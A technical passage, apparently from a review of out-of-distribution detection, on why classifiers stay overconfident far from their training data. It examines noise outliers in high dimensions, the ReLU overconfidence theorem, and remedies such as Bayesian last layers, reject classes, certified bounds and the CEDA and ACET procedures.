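The number of points needed before any widening also grows with dimension. A hundred points in a square correspond to a ten-by-ten grid, and the same spacing in ten dimensions takes ten billion points. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and at d = 3,072 the factor 2.5^d has more than 1,200 digits.

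Function-space methods, a related approach, face the same problem. They specify how a network's outputs should behave, such as being uncertain away from the data, and impose this at a set of "context points", which play the role of outliers. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for such methods, warns that the network is constrained only at these points, so they should span the whole region where the model will make predictions.

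Its advice for training is to keep the set small and draw a new one at every step. The total is then much larger than any one set. For example, drawing 100 new points at each of 10,000 steps gives a million. For calculating uncertainty later, *laplax* recommends low-discrepancy sequences, which fill a box more evenly than random draws do. This reduces the number of points needed somewhat, but a grid with only two points per axis still has 1,024 points in ten dimensions and over a million in twenty. *FSP-Laplace* (2024), which presents a method of this kind, generally uses uniform context points but samples from other datasets when the inputs have many dimensions.

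### How much random points lower confidence on the data

Some random outliers land among the familiar inputs unless the overlap is removed. In that region, the ideal prediction mixes the correct answer with the uniform distribution. The size of this effect changes with the input dimension.

Suppose that each of d features independently follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the outliers are uniform on [−3, 3]^d. The outlier density is (1/6)^d everywhere in the box. The data density varies, so take a typical data point, one where the logarithm of the density equals its average over the data. The squared distance of such a point from the centre is d, and the density there is (2πe)^(−d/2), or about (1/4.13)^d. The ratio of the two is

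$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}}} = \left(\frac{\sqrt{2\pi e}}{6}\right)^{d} \approx 0.69^{\,d}$$

With a penalty weight λ of 1, the weight on the correct answer is 1/(1 + 0.69^d), where d is the input dimension. If there are two classes and the correct confidence is 0.95, the ideal output is 0.77 in one dimension, 0.81 in two and 0.94 in ten. The drop in confidence can be larger at less typical points. In one dimension, uniform noise is about three times as dense as the data at two standard deviations from the centre, so a correct confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.61 there.

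A wider box lowers the density of outliers around the data. The table shows the same calculation for boxes two and four times as wide, along with the number of points needed in ten dimensions to match the density in the smallest box.

| Sampling range on each axis | Ideal confidence, d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 10 | Points needed for equal density, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1× |
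| −6 to 6 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1,024× |
| −12 to 12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 | about 1 million× |

In one or two dimensions, widening the range is sensible because it restores much of the lost confidence and the extra points take little compute. In ten dimensions there is almost no lost confidence to restore, so widening the range is worthwhile only if the network will receive inputs from the outer region.

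The loss averages over the outliers, so drawing more of them from the same box does not change the ideal confidence. It only affects how closely a trained network approaches that ideal.

When the inputs have few dimensions, a more direct remedy is to discard every random point that falls among the training data. Vernekar and colleagues did this by leaving out everything within three standard deviations of a class centre. This requires knowing where the training data lie, which is easy for two artificial clusters but difficult for a table with thirty columns.

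### Where the noise goes in high dimensions

As the number of dimensions rises, fewer and fewer random points fall among the data. For the standard normal example, take the smallest ball around the centre that contains 95% of the data. With outliers drawn from [−3, 3]^d, the share that lands in this ball is:

| Dimensions | Share of outliers among the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 10 | about 8% |
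| 100 | less than one in a trillion |

This is why the network no longer loses confidence on familiar inputs. It also means the outliers stop providing information about where the data end. In 100 dimensions, a network could assign high confidence to a region far larger than the one the data occupy without any random outlier landing there.

The distances between random points also become nearly equal, relative to their size, as the dimension grows. *CFOF* (2019), a paper on anomaly detection, cites the standard result that the average distance between random vectors with independent components grows as the square root of the dimension, while the variance of the distance approaches a constant. The same happens with distances from a fixed centre, so noise in high dimensions occupies a thin shell.

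If each of an image's 3,072 values is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the image's distance from plain grey, with every value at 0.5, averages about 16, with a standard deviation of only 0.13. Its expected mean brightness is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.005, so practically every noise image has a brightness between 0.48 and 0.52. Photographs vary far more in brightness. Noise images are also equally rough throughout, because neighbouring values differ by a third of the full range on average, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

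A network can therefore recognise all the noise from a crude cue such as brightness or roughness, and give uniform predictions whenever that cue is present. Unfamiliar photographs lack the cue too, so this training may not lower the network's confidence on them. This would explain why the network that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained perfectly separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise but did no better than guessing on other OOD inputs.

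The same difficulty arises in noise-contrastive estimation, which learns the density of data by training a classifier to tell the data from noise. *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (2022), a thesis on the method, explains that if the noise differs too much from the data, the task is trivial and training is ineffective. It adds that simple noise such as a Gaussian is insufficient for structured data with many dimensions.

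*LUNAR* (2021), which presents an anomaly detector for tables of numbers, makes a similar point about uniform noise. After scaling, the features run from 0 to 1, but normal data take up only a small part of that box, so many uniform samples lie too far from the normal data to help the detector learn the boundary. *LUNAR* therefore adds harder examples, made by adding Gaussian noise to some of the features in normal rows. These examples still look normal in most columns, so the detector can't pick them out by a crude cue.

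The theoretical argument for uniform noise, which *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) also cites, does not help here because it assumes unlimited samples, and no feasible number of samples approximates that limit in 3,072 dimensions.

### Why the arithmetic can be too pessimistic

Two assumptions in the calculations above are not quite true of real networks and data: that each outlier affects only its immediate surroundings, and that all directions are equally important.

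A network's outputs usually change gradually between nearby inputs. Suppose that the difference between two logits can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and that training has made them equal at every outlier. Two units from an outlier, the difference is then at most 1 and confidence at most 73%. Five units away, the limits are 2.5 and 92%. Two and five units are the average distances to the nearest outlier in Lee and colleagues' small and large squares. A smoother network would need fewer outliers for the same limit on confidence. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) relies on the same property. It specifies high uncertainty at the context points, which smoothness constraints extend to nearby regions.

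Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks*, trained networks on a one-dimensional regression task and specified either smooth or rough behaviour away from the data. Ten points were enough to impose the smooth behaviour but too few for the rough behaviour, for which a hundred worked. Even smooth behaviour can require more points in higher dimensions, because a function that is smooth along every axis can vary in many more independent ways in a hundred dimensions than in one.

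Real data also tend to vary in far fewer ways than they have features. If the readings of ten thermometers in a building depend almost entirely on the outdoor temperature and the heating, they lie close to a two-dimensional sheet in a ten-dimensional space, and the intrinsic dimension is two. Covering 2.5 times the range of both outdoor temperature and heating level then takes about 6 times as many points, rather than the 9,500 times as many needed if all ten readings varied independently. Off the sheet, the readings are inconsistent with one another. A network may be able to learn a single measure of inconsistency that works in all the remaining directions, without a dense sample of each.

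Uniform noise makes poor use of this structure. Ten independent random temperatures almost always differ widely, so they train the network to recognise large disagreements. Such samples rarely include cases where one thermometer has drifted by two degrees, or where all ten agree on an unprecedented temperature. To benefit from low intrinsic dimension, one has to draw outliers close to the sheet or along it.

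A second 2019 paper by the group that tested edge outliers, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, presents a method that does so. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues used a generative network to describe each handwritten digit with eight numbers. The images have 784 pixels, which leaves 776 directions perpendicular to the sheet at every image. The researchers moved training images a short way in random perpendicular directions, and also generated images near the edge of the data on the sheet itself. They estimated that covering all directions would take many outliers for every training image, but found that a few were enough in practice.

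Vernekar and colleagues' classifier accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters at a threshold that accepted 95% of digits, compared with 31% for a classifier trained by Lee and colleagues' method. Vernekar and colleagues changed both the source of the outliers and the loss, since they used a reject class, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. It shows that good detection is possible with far fewer outliers than the volume of the space would suggest.

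### Evidence from tables of measurements

Tables with a modest number of columns have more dimensions than the two-dimensional examples but fewer than photographs. In *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, Sipple (2020) used uniform noise to detect failures in climate-control equipment. After scaling the features, Sipple sampled each one from 0.05 below its smallest observed value to 0.05 above its largest, then trained a neural network to separate the data from this noise. The method is simpler than outlier exposure because there are no classes whose confidence the noise could lower, but it also requires choosing the range and number of random points.

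Sipple argues that one benefit of high dimension is that few noise points land in the normal region, where their label would be wrong. If each feature has a range of 1, the margins make the sampling box 1.1 wide, so the data's range covers 91% of each axis. It therefore covers 39% of the box's volume with 10 features and 3% with 36. These are upper limits on the share of mislabelled noise points, because real data fill only part of their range.

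The table gives AUROC scores for the network and the best of four established detectors that do not train on noise. AUROC here measures how well each method separates anomalies from normal rows.

| Dataset | Features | Network trained on uniform noise | Best of four other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulcross (artificial) | 4 | 99% | 90% |
| Mammography | 6 | 84% | 86% |
| Smart buildings | 7 | 93% | 80% |
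| Shuttle | 9 | 96% | 96% |
| Forest cover | 10 | 86% | 93% |
| Satellite | 36 | 73% | 71% |

The lowest score was on the table with the most features, but every method did badly on it, so dimension may not be the cause. Sipple also tested artificial data with 4, 8, 16 and 32 features, and the noise-trained detectors outperformed the other four at every size. Replacing a quarter of the features with pure noise reduced AUROC by less than four percentage points.

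The best number of noise points per data point ranged from 30 for the shuttle data to 60 for the satellite data. Sipple remarks that the number does not appear to grow exponentially with dimension. It did not grow fast enough to keep the density of the noise constant. The shuttle data had over a million noise points, equivalent to a grid with about five points per axis. The satellite data had about 300,000, or 1.4 points per axis. Noise this sparse cannot have covered the whole boundary, so the network must have learned it by relying on regularities in the data and on its own smoothness.

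These proportions would be risky with a uniform target. If every point counts equally in the loss, 60 noise points per data point act like a λ of 60. In the standard normal example with four features, that would lower a correct confidence of 0.95 to 0.53. With fewer than 11 features, noise would outweigh the data at a typical data point. This matters much less for a detector that only ranks inputs, though Sipple warns that with few dimensions, too much noise can prevent the classifier from learning a boundary.

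At the time of publication, the method was monitoring more than 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings, with between 4 and 20 measurements per device. Over 44% of the anomalies it found led to a call for a technician.

One can also add noise to the training inputs and vary its size, instead of sampling from a box. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) did this in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* for a model that predicts flight delays from eight features and can select flights with uncertain predictions for labeling. They tried noise variances from 0.1 to 1.0. Every variance reduced the prediction error of a Bayesian network, which represents uncertainty about its weights, and variances below 0.6 gave the best results on a measure that also accounts for the uncertainty of the predictions.

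With a simpler model, which predicts whether an input is OOD, Hafner and colleagues found that smaller noise improved the combined measure but increased the prediction error. This trade-off would be expected if outliers closer to the data overlap more with legitimate inputs. When the Bayesian network trained on all 700,000 flights, adding the outliers made no difference to the combined measure and raised the typical error slightly, from 24.59 to 24.71 minutes. There was little to gain in that test because the training data already resembled the test data.

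Segonne and colleagues criticise this and similar methods for letting the outliers interfere with the main prediction. Their method trains the prediction first and uses outliers only afterwards, to adjust the uncertainty. This is possible because their network has separate outputs for prediction and uncertainty, whereas in an ordinary classifier the same logits determine both the label and the confidence.

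Cinquin and Bamler also used uniform points for eleven regression datasets with between 2 and 49 features, taking 500 points for each. This is equivalent to about 22 points per axis with 2 features, but barely more than one with 49. Their method had the best average rank for prediction error among those they compared, so the sparse points evidently did not harm predictions on familiar inputs. This result is only weak evidence of how well the points controlled uncertainty elsewhere.

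For images of 784 pixels, the source of the points mattered a great deal. They trained one network on MNIST digits and another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and tested each on the other's dataset. In one version, half of the points were training images and half were uniform noise over twice the normal range of pixel values. In another, the points were images of handwritten Japanese characters. With the noise, a single threshold correctly classified 92% of inputs as familiar or OOD for the digit network and 85% for the clothing network. With the characters, these figures rose to 98% and 99.7%, but calibration error on familiar clothing also rose, from 2.0% to 4.2%. The networks' classification accuracy hardly changed.

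The benefit also depended on the training method. For one of the two other function-space methods that Cinquin and Bamler tested, replacing the noise with characters lowered the detection score on clothing from 80% to 78%.

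## Why confidence returns beyond the sampled range

Inputs can fall outside any sampling range, however wide. The theorem of Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks still applies there, so high confidence almost always returns far enough out, regardless of how the network was trained on outliers within the range. The proof also shows which changes to a network would prevent this.

### The proof

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so for any input each unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, which divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

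Each region is convex, so the straight line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin along a ray. The ray cannot return to a region it has left, because the stretch in between would then have to belong to the region too. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that final region, the logit of class k at the point αx is αs_k + a_k, where a_k is a constant and s_k is the slope of class k in the direction of x. If class m has the steepest slope, its probability is

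$$p_m(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m} e^{\alpha(s_k-s_m)+a_k-a_m}}$$

Every difference s_k − s_m is negative, so as α grows, every exponential shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1. The constants affect only how large α must be before the confidence gets close to 1.

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no two classes have identical weights on the input within a region. A randomly chosen direction then has zero probability of producing a tie. They know of no way to enforce identical weights, and find it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce them unless the output is constant anyway.

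A network with one input and two classes shows both the rule and the exception. Class A lies around x = 2 and class B around x = −2, and the training outliers lie between 4 and 10 on both sides. Write R(t) for the ReLU function. To the right of zero, let the logit of A minus the logit of B be

$$2R(x) - 4R(x-2) + 2.05R(x-4)$$

The difference rises to 4 at x = 2, where confidence is 98%, and falls to zero at x = 4. Beyond that point all three units are on, and the slope is 2 − 4 + 2.05 = 0.05.

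| x | Difference between logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 50 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 99.2% |

At x = 10, the edge of the sampling range, the loss on an outlier is 0.704, barely above its minimum of 0.693, so further training can reduce it very little. But the small slope that remains is enough to make the model fully confident again further out.

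Suppose the left side mirrors the right, except that the last weight is exactly 2. The slopes then cancel, and confidence stays at 50% however far left the input is. But a weight of 1.95 or 2.05 fits the outliers nearly as well, so gradient descent is unlikely to land on exactly 2.

Temperature scaling does not help because it makes the slopes shallower but not equal. A reject class only adds another slope, and ordinary training does not ensure that it is the steepest.

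### Which networks and inputs escape the theorem

The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, the usual kinds of pooling, and the leaky variant of ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on how networks generalise beyond their training data, says people often overstate such results and emphasises that the theorem is about ReLU.

The theorem does not cover networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that this rescaling keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation does not, because it takes its scale from the training data, so a distant input can still produce huge features. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a theory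 of how networks train to prove that a single layer normalisation keeps a fully trained network's output bounded at any distance from the data. However, a bounded output need not be uniform. With two classes, a logit difference capped at 10 still allows a confidence of 99.995%.

Another reason the theorem does not apply to images is that pixel values have fixed limits, usually 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled indefinitely and remain valid. The network may still be overconfident within those limits, as Hein and colleagues found when they tried the proof's construction on real networks.

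The researchers multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor until a network reached 99.9% confidence, and recorded the median factor needed over 10,000 trials. They compared ordinary networks with networks given adversarial noise training, which searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and penalises high confidence there. They also projected the scaled images back into the valid range and counted how often confidence exceeded 95%.

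| Training data | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, adversarial noise training | Overconfident on valid images, ordinary | Overconfident on valid images, adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Every network eventually reached 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts. The MNIST network needed a factor so large that no real sensor would produce such an input, which solves the problem for practical purposes. The median factor did not change for CIFAR-100 and did not double for house numbers.

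The results on valid images are more encouraging: overconfidence nearly vanished on three of the four datasets, but half of the images still fooled the house-number network. Scaling an image by that network's median factor of about 50 and projecting it back to the valid range sets about 98% of its values to the maximum, so these images are mostly blank with scattered dark spots, unlike the smooth noise used in training.

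Training on outliers can therefore lower confidence across the range it samples, and sometimes far beyond, but it cannot guarantee low confidence at every distance. Pixel values have a fixed range, so for images the problem is how well the training outliers cover that range. Measurements such as prices or sensor readings may have no natural limit, but checking that each value lies within the sampled range would catch inputs outside it before they reach the network.

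### Scores that fade with distance

A more thorough solution is to change the model so that all logits, or all class probabilities, become equal far away. Radial basis function networks do this automatically. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points x_l:

$$z_k(x)=\sum_{l} w_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Far from every training point all the bumps vanish, so all logits go to zero and every class gets 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that each probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

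$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

Here A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, confidence is guaranteed to be at most 51% at a distance of 2.5. Increasing A a thousandfold only raises this distance to 3.6, because the bumps shrink so fast with distance. However, the formula uses plain distance between inputs, which is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. Hein and colleagues trained only ReLU networks in their experiments, and left finding deep networks with a comparable guarantee as an open problem.

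Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added two density models to a ReLU classifier, one for the labelled data and one for the outliers, each a mixture of 100 Gaussians. The final prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's output and the uniform distribution. The weights are those of the ideal predictor derived earlier, with estimated densities in place of the true ones. Because this mixing is built into the model, it also applies where there were no training examples, whereas a network trained only with the uniform-target loss has to learn it from examples.

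The guarantee requires the outlier Gaussians to be wider than those for the labelled data. A one-dimensional example has one Gaussian of each kind, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 for the data and 2 for the outliers. At x = 5, the outlier density is about 6,000 times the data density. With ten classes and a penalty weight of 1, the combined confidence there is 10.02% even if the classifier gives one class 100%. As the distance grows, the combined confidence tends to 1/K for K classes.

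The same formula limits confidence over a whole neighbourhood. Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform noise images for each of five datasets and computed how far each image could be changed before the limit rose above 1.1/K, where K is the number of classes (11% for ten classes). They then searched within that distance for images that fooled various detectors. The search always found an image with higher confidence than the median familiar input for networks trained with outlier exposure, but never for their own model.

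The combined model misclassified 5.8% of CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 4.7% for outlier exposure and 5.6% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 25.9%, compared with 24.7% for outlier exposure and 23.3% for ordinary training. It detected ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) photographs about as well as outlier exposure did. Its guarantee is of little use near the training data, because Gaussian mixtures describe photographs too crudely to separate a near-OOD image from a familiar one.

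One can also fit the density to the network's internal features, where simple distributions may work better than on raw pixels. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem that, under mild conditions, a density fitted to ReLU features tends to zero far from the data, and the model's measure of supporting evidence falls with it.

### Bayesian last layers

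A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a probability distribution for its weights, instead of using one fixed set. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) found that treating only the last layer this way is enough to reduce overconfidence far from the training data. This can be done after training, without changing the rest of the network.

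With two classes, let φ be the features that feed the last layer, and let its weights follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. A standard approximation replaces the logit difference μᵀφ with

$$\frac{\mu^{\top}\varphi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\varphi^{\top}\Sigma\varphi}}$$

Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to distance. The numerator and the square root do too, so their ratio approaches a constant instead of growing forever. The sign never changes, so the predicted classes stay the same.

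The constant can still be large. With a single feature and a mean weight of 1, a variance of 0.25 gives a limit of 96% confidence, and a variance of 4 gives 69%. The larger variance also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. At φ = 2, the ordinary network would be 88% confident, while the Bayesian versions would be 84% and 68% confident. Kristiadi and colleagues chose this trade-off by tuning the prior variance for high confidence on validation data and low confidence on uniform noise, so their method also uses an outlier set, though only to fit one number.

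In a test with two CIFAR-10 classes and noise multiplied by 100, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%. Confidence on familiar photographs also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes were uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but only from 100% to 99.9% for MNIST. Making every layer Bayesian lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but increased prediction time on the test set from 0.9 to 21.5 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the ordinary network.

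*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, removes the confidence that remains in the limit. In the earlier method, the variance grows with the square of the distance. The follow-up adds a term equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The square root then grows faster than the numerator, so the ratio falls to zero and uncertainty reaches its maximum. The extension leaves predictions near the data unaffected and takes little computation to add to a trained Bayesian network.

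### An extra class whose score grows fastest

Rashid and colleagues keep ordinary training and make sure that a reject class wins far from the data. Their method, PreLoad, gives this class the logit

$$z_{K+1}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\varphi_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j>0$$

where φ_j are the features feeding the last layer. The ordinary logits grow linearly with the features and this one grows with their squares. They prove that no ordinary class can approach 100% confidence in the limit, and that in a ReLU network the reject class has the highest probability far out in almost every direction.

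The theorem does not set the distance at which the reject class takes over. If an ordinary logit is 3t at distance t and the reject logit is 0.01t² − 5, the reject class does so only at about t = 302. PreLoad therefore also trains the reject class on real outliers so that it works at shorter distances.

Rashid and colleagues tested networks on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six OOD test sets that were more realistic. The table shows FPR95, again the share of OOD inputs accepted, for networks trained from scratch.

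| Method | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, six test sets | CIFAR-100, scaled noise | CIFAR-100, six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51% | 100% | 77% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 12% | 100% | 60% |
| Ordinary reject class | 20% | 6% | 20% | 28% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0% | 38% | 0% | 66% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6% | 0% | 26% |

Outlier exposure made no difference on the scaled noise, even though it used 300,000 real images as outliers. The 20% for the ordinary reject class is an average over five runs, and the reported spread is consistent with four runs that rejected everything and one that accepted everything. We would expect this split if the outcome depends on which class happens to have the steepest slope.

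PreLoad was the only method in this comparison that did well on both kinds of input. Like other methods with a reject class, it needs an outlier set and a system that checks the extra output. On MNIST, it accepted 6.6% of the realistic OOD inputs, compared with 5.5% for outlier exposure, a difference within the margin of error.

### Certified limits close to outliers

Outlier exposure may give a CIFAR-10 classifier low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, but tiny changes to the pixels can raise that confidence again. Guarantees about distant inputs do not help here. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained networks with a proven limit on confidence for every image within a small distance of an outlier.

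Interval bound propagation computes the limit by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every difference between logits, which sets an upper limit on confidence. Training then minimises this limit on the outliers. For one chimpanzee photograph, the method guarantees that confidence stays below 22.7% for any change of up to 0.01 in each pixel value.

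Bitterwolf and colleagues measure the guarantee over many images by computing AUROC with the upper limit on confidence in place of the actual confidence on OOD inputs. A network trained on house numbers had a classification accuracy of 96.3% and reached a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 photographs, for changes of up to 0.03.

CIFAR-10 was harder. Imposing the limit on all outliers gave a guaranteed AUROC of 54% against CIFAR-100 photographs, but AUROC on the unaltered photographs fell to 70%, compared with 84% for ordinary training. The outlier set still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so certifying low confidence around them also lowered confidence on in-distribution inputs. Imposing the limit only on the easiest 80% of outliers raised AUROC on the unaltered photographs to 86% but reduced the guaranteed AUROC to 42%.

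Interval bounds become loose in deep networks, which restricted this method to fairly shallow classifiers with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) avoids this problem by certifying a small separate network that estimates r(x), the probability that an input is in-distribution. The class probabilities come from a classifier of any design, and the two outputs combine as in the ideal predictor. Even if an attacker drives the classifier's confidence to 100%, the combined confidence cannot exceed r + (1 − r)/K. With ten classes and a certified r of at most 0.2, that limit is 28%.

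The small network also protects against high confidence on distant inputs. Its last hidden features are never negative, and Meinke and colleagues force all the weights on them to be negative, so as the features grow along a ray, r falls to zero and the prediction becomes uniform. The proof requires at least one feature to keep growing, which held in every case they checked.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, compared with 94.9% for outlier exposure, and the extra network increased memory use by less than a third. The guaranteed AUROC was 53% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and 17% to 23% for CIFAR-100 against three sets of photographs. These guarantees are weak, but attacks reduced the AUROC of outlier exposure to almost zero in the same tests. For larger photographs of nine types of animal, the guaranteed AUROC was 58% against flowers and 67% against aircraft. No method available in 2021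 could guarantee a useful FPR95 under attack.

Later work tries to provide this protection without retraining the classifier. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) certifies any classifier's confidence around an OOD input by adding random noise and removing it with a diffusion model. The certificate covers changes whose total size is limited, but not those limited only in how much each pixel changes. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score many noisy copies of an input and combine the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Under attack, their detector beats earlier ones by up to 40 points of AUROC, but they describe its resistance as empirical, so a stronger attack might still defeat it.

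## Training on noise images, and noise before training

Noise images are easy to make, but training on them may lower confidence only on noise. Hein and colleagues tested two procedures on image classifiers. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) is the adversarial noise training from their scaling test.

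### How CEDA and ACET work

One CEDA training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Make an equal number of noise images. For half of them, put the pixels of a training image in random order. For the rest, draw every pixel value uniformly at random.
3. Blur all the noise images with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is between 1 and 2.5 pixels.
4. Stretch the contrast so that the values again span the range from 0 to 1.
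5. Add the cross-entropy on the labelled images to a penalty for confidence on the noise, with a penalty weight of 1, and update the weights.

In raw uniform noise, neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated. Blurring raises the correlation between neighbours to about 0.78 with the narrowest filter and 0.96 with the widest, so the images show soft blotches instead of static. It also removes most of the contrast, cutting the standard deviation of the pixel values from 0.29 to between 0.08 and 0.03, which is why step 4 is needed.

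The penalty on noise is the logarithm of the confidence, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use cross-entropy with the uniform distribution. Both are smallest when every class gets probability 1/K, but their gradients differ. In the earlier example, where cat, dog and horse get 67%, 24% and 9%, cross-entropy with the uniform distribution raises the logit for "horse" the most, while the logarithm of the confidence raises the logit for "dog", the runner-up, the most.

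The second gradient also shrinks toward zero as confidence approaches 100%. With ten classes and a confidence of 99.9%, its derivative for the top class is 0.001, compared with 0.899 for the uniform target. This should matter little in CEDA, because the noise is present from the first training step and the network has no time to become so confident on it.

ACET adds a search between steps 4 and 5. It starts from a noise image and changes the pixels 40 times, each time to raise the network's confidence. Each change alters a pixel value by up to 0.0075, so the total change can just reach the permitted maximum of 0.3. The penalty then applies to the altered image. Because of the search, ACET needs roughly twenty times as many gradient computations per training step as CEDA.

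Hein and colleagues argue that the search almost never turns generic noise into a recognisable object, even though a change of 0.3 per pixel is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered images they show contain no visible trace of a digit or an object. If the search did produce recognisable objects, the network would learn to be uncertain about legitimate images.

### What the image experiments found

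Hein and colleagues trained networks from scratch with each procedure and with ordinary training. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks. The "adversarial noise" comes from a search of 200 steps, five times as many as in training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| New noise of the training kind | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
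| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet photographs of other subjects | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

On new noise, both procedures reached the lowest confidence possible with ten classes. Neither lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 or harmed accuracy. The test error was 8.87% with ordinary training, 8.87% with CEDA and 8.44% with ACET.

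Among the real images in the table, noise training helped only with house numbers, for which either procedure raised AUROC from 85% to 98%. For CIFAR-100 photographs, AUROC stayed between 85% and 86%. A classifier trained on noise was therefore as confident as before on unfamiliar photographs, which are the outliers most like its training data.

The results for other labelled datasets follow a similar pattern.

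| Labelled data | OOD images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| House numbers | Classrooms | 72.2% | 36.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 73.2% | 55.1% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 57.0% | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 56.0% | 54.7% | 53.0% |

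Noise did lower confidence on photographs when the labelled data were house numbers, probably because house numbers are a narrow category that a network can learn fairly precisely even from crude counterexamples. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 cover animals, vehicles and much else, and a new photograph shares textures and shapes with many of their training images. Handwritten letters similarly share strokes with digits.

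CEDA and ACET changed test error on these datasets by less than a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the error was 31.97% with ordinary training, 32.74% with CEDA and 32.24% with ACET. On house numbers, it was about 3.5% for all three. On MNIST, it rose from 0.51% to 0.74% with CEDA and 0.66% with ACET, which is a small absolute change but noticeable for such an easy task.

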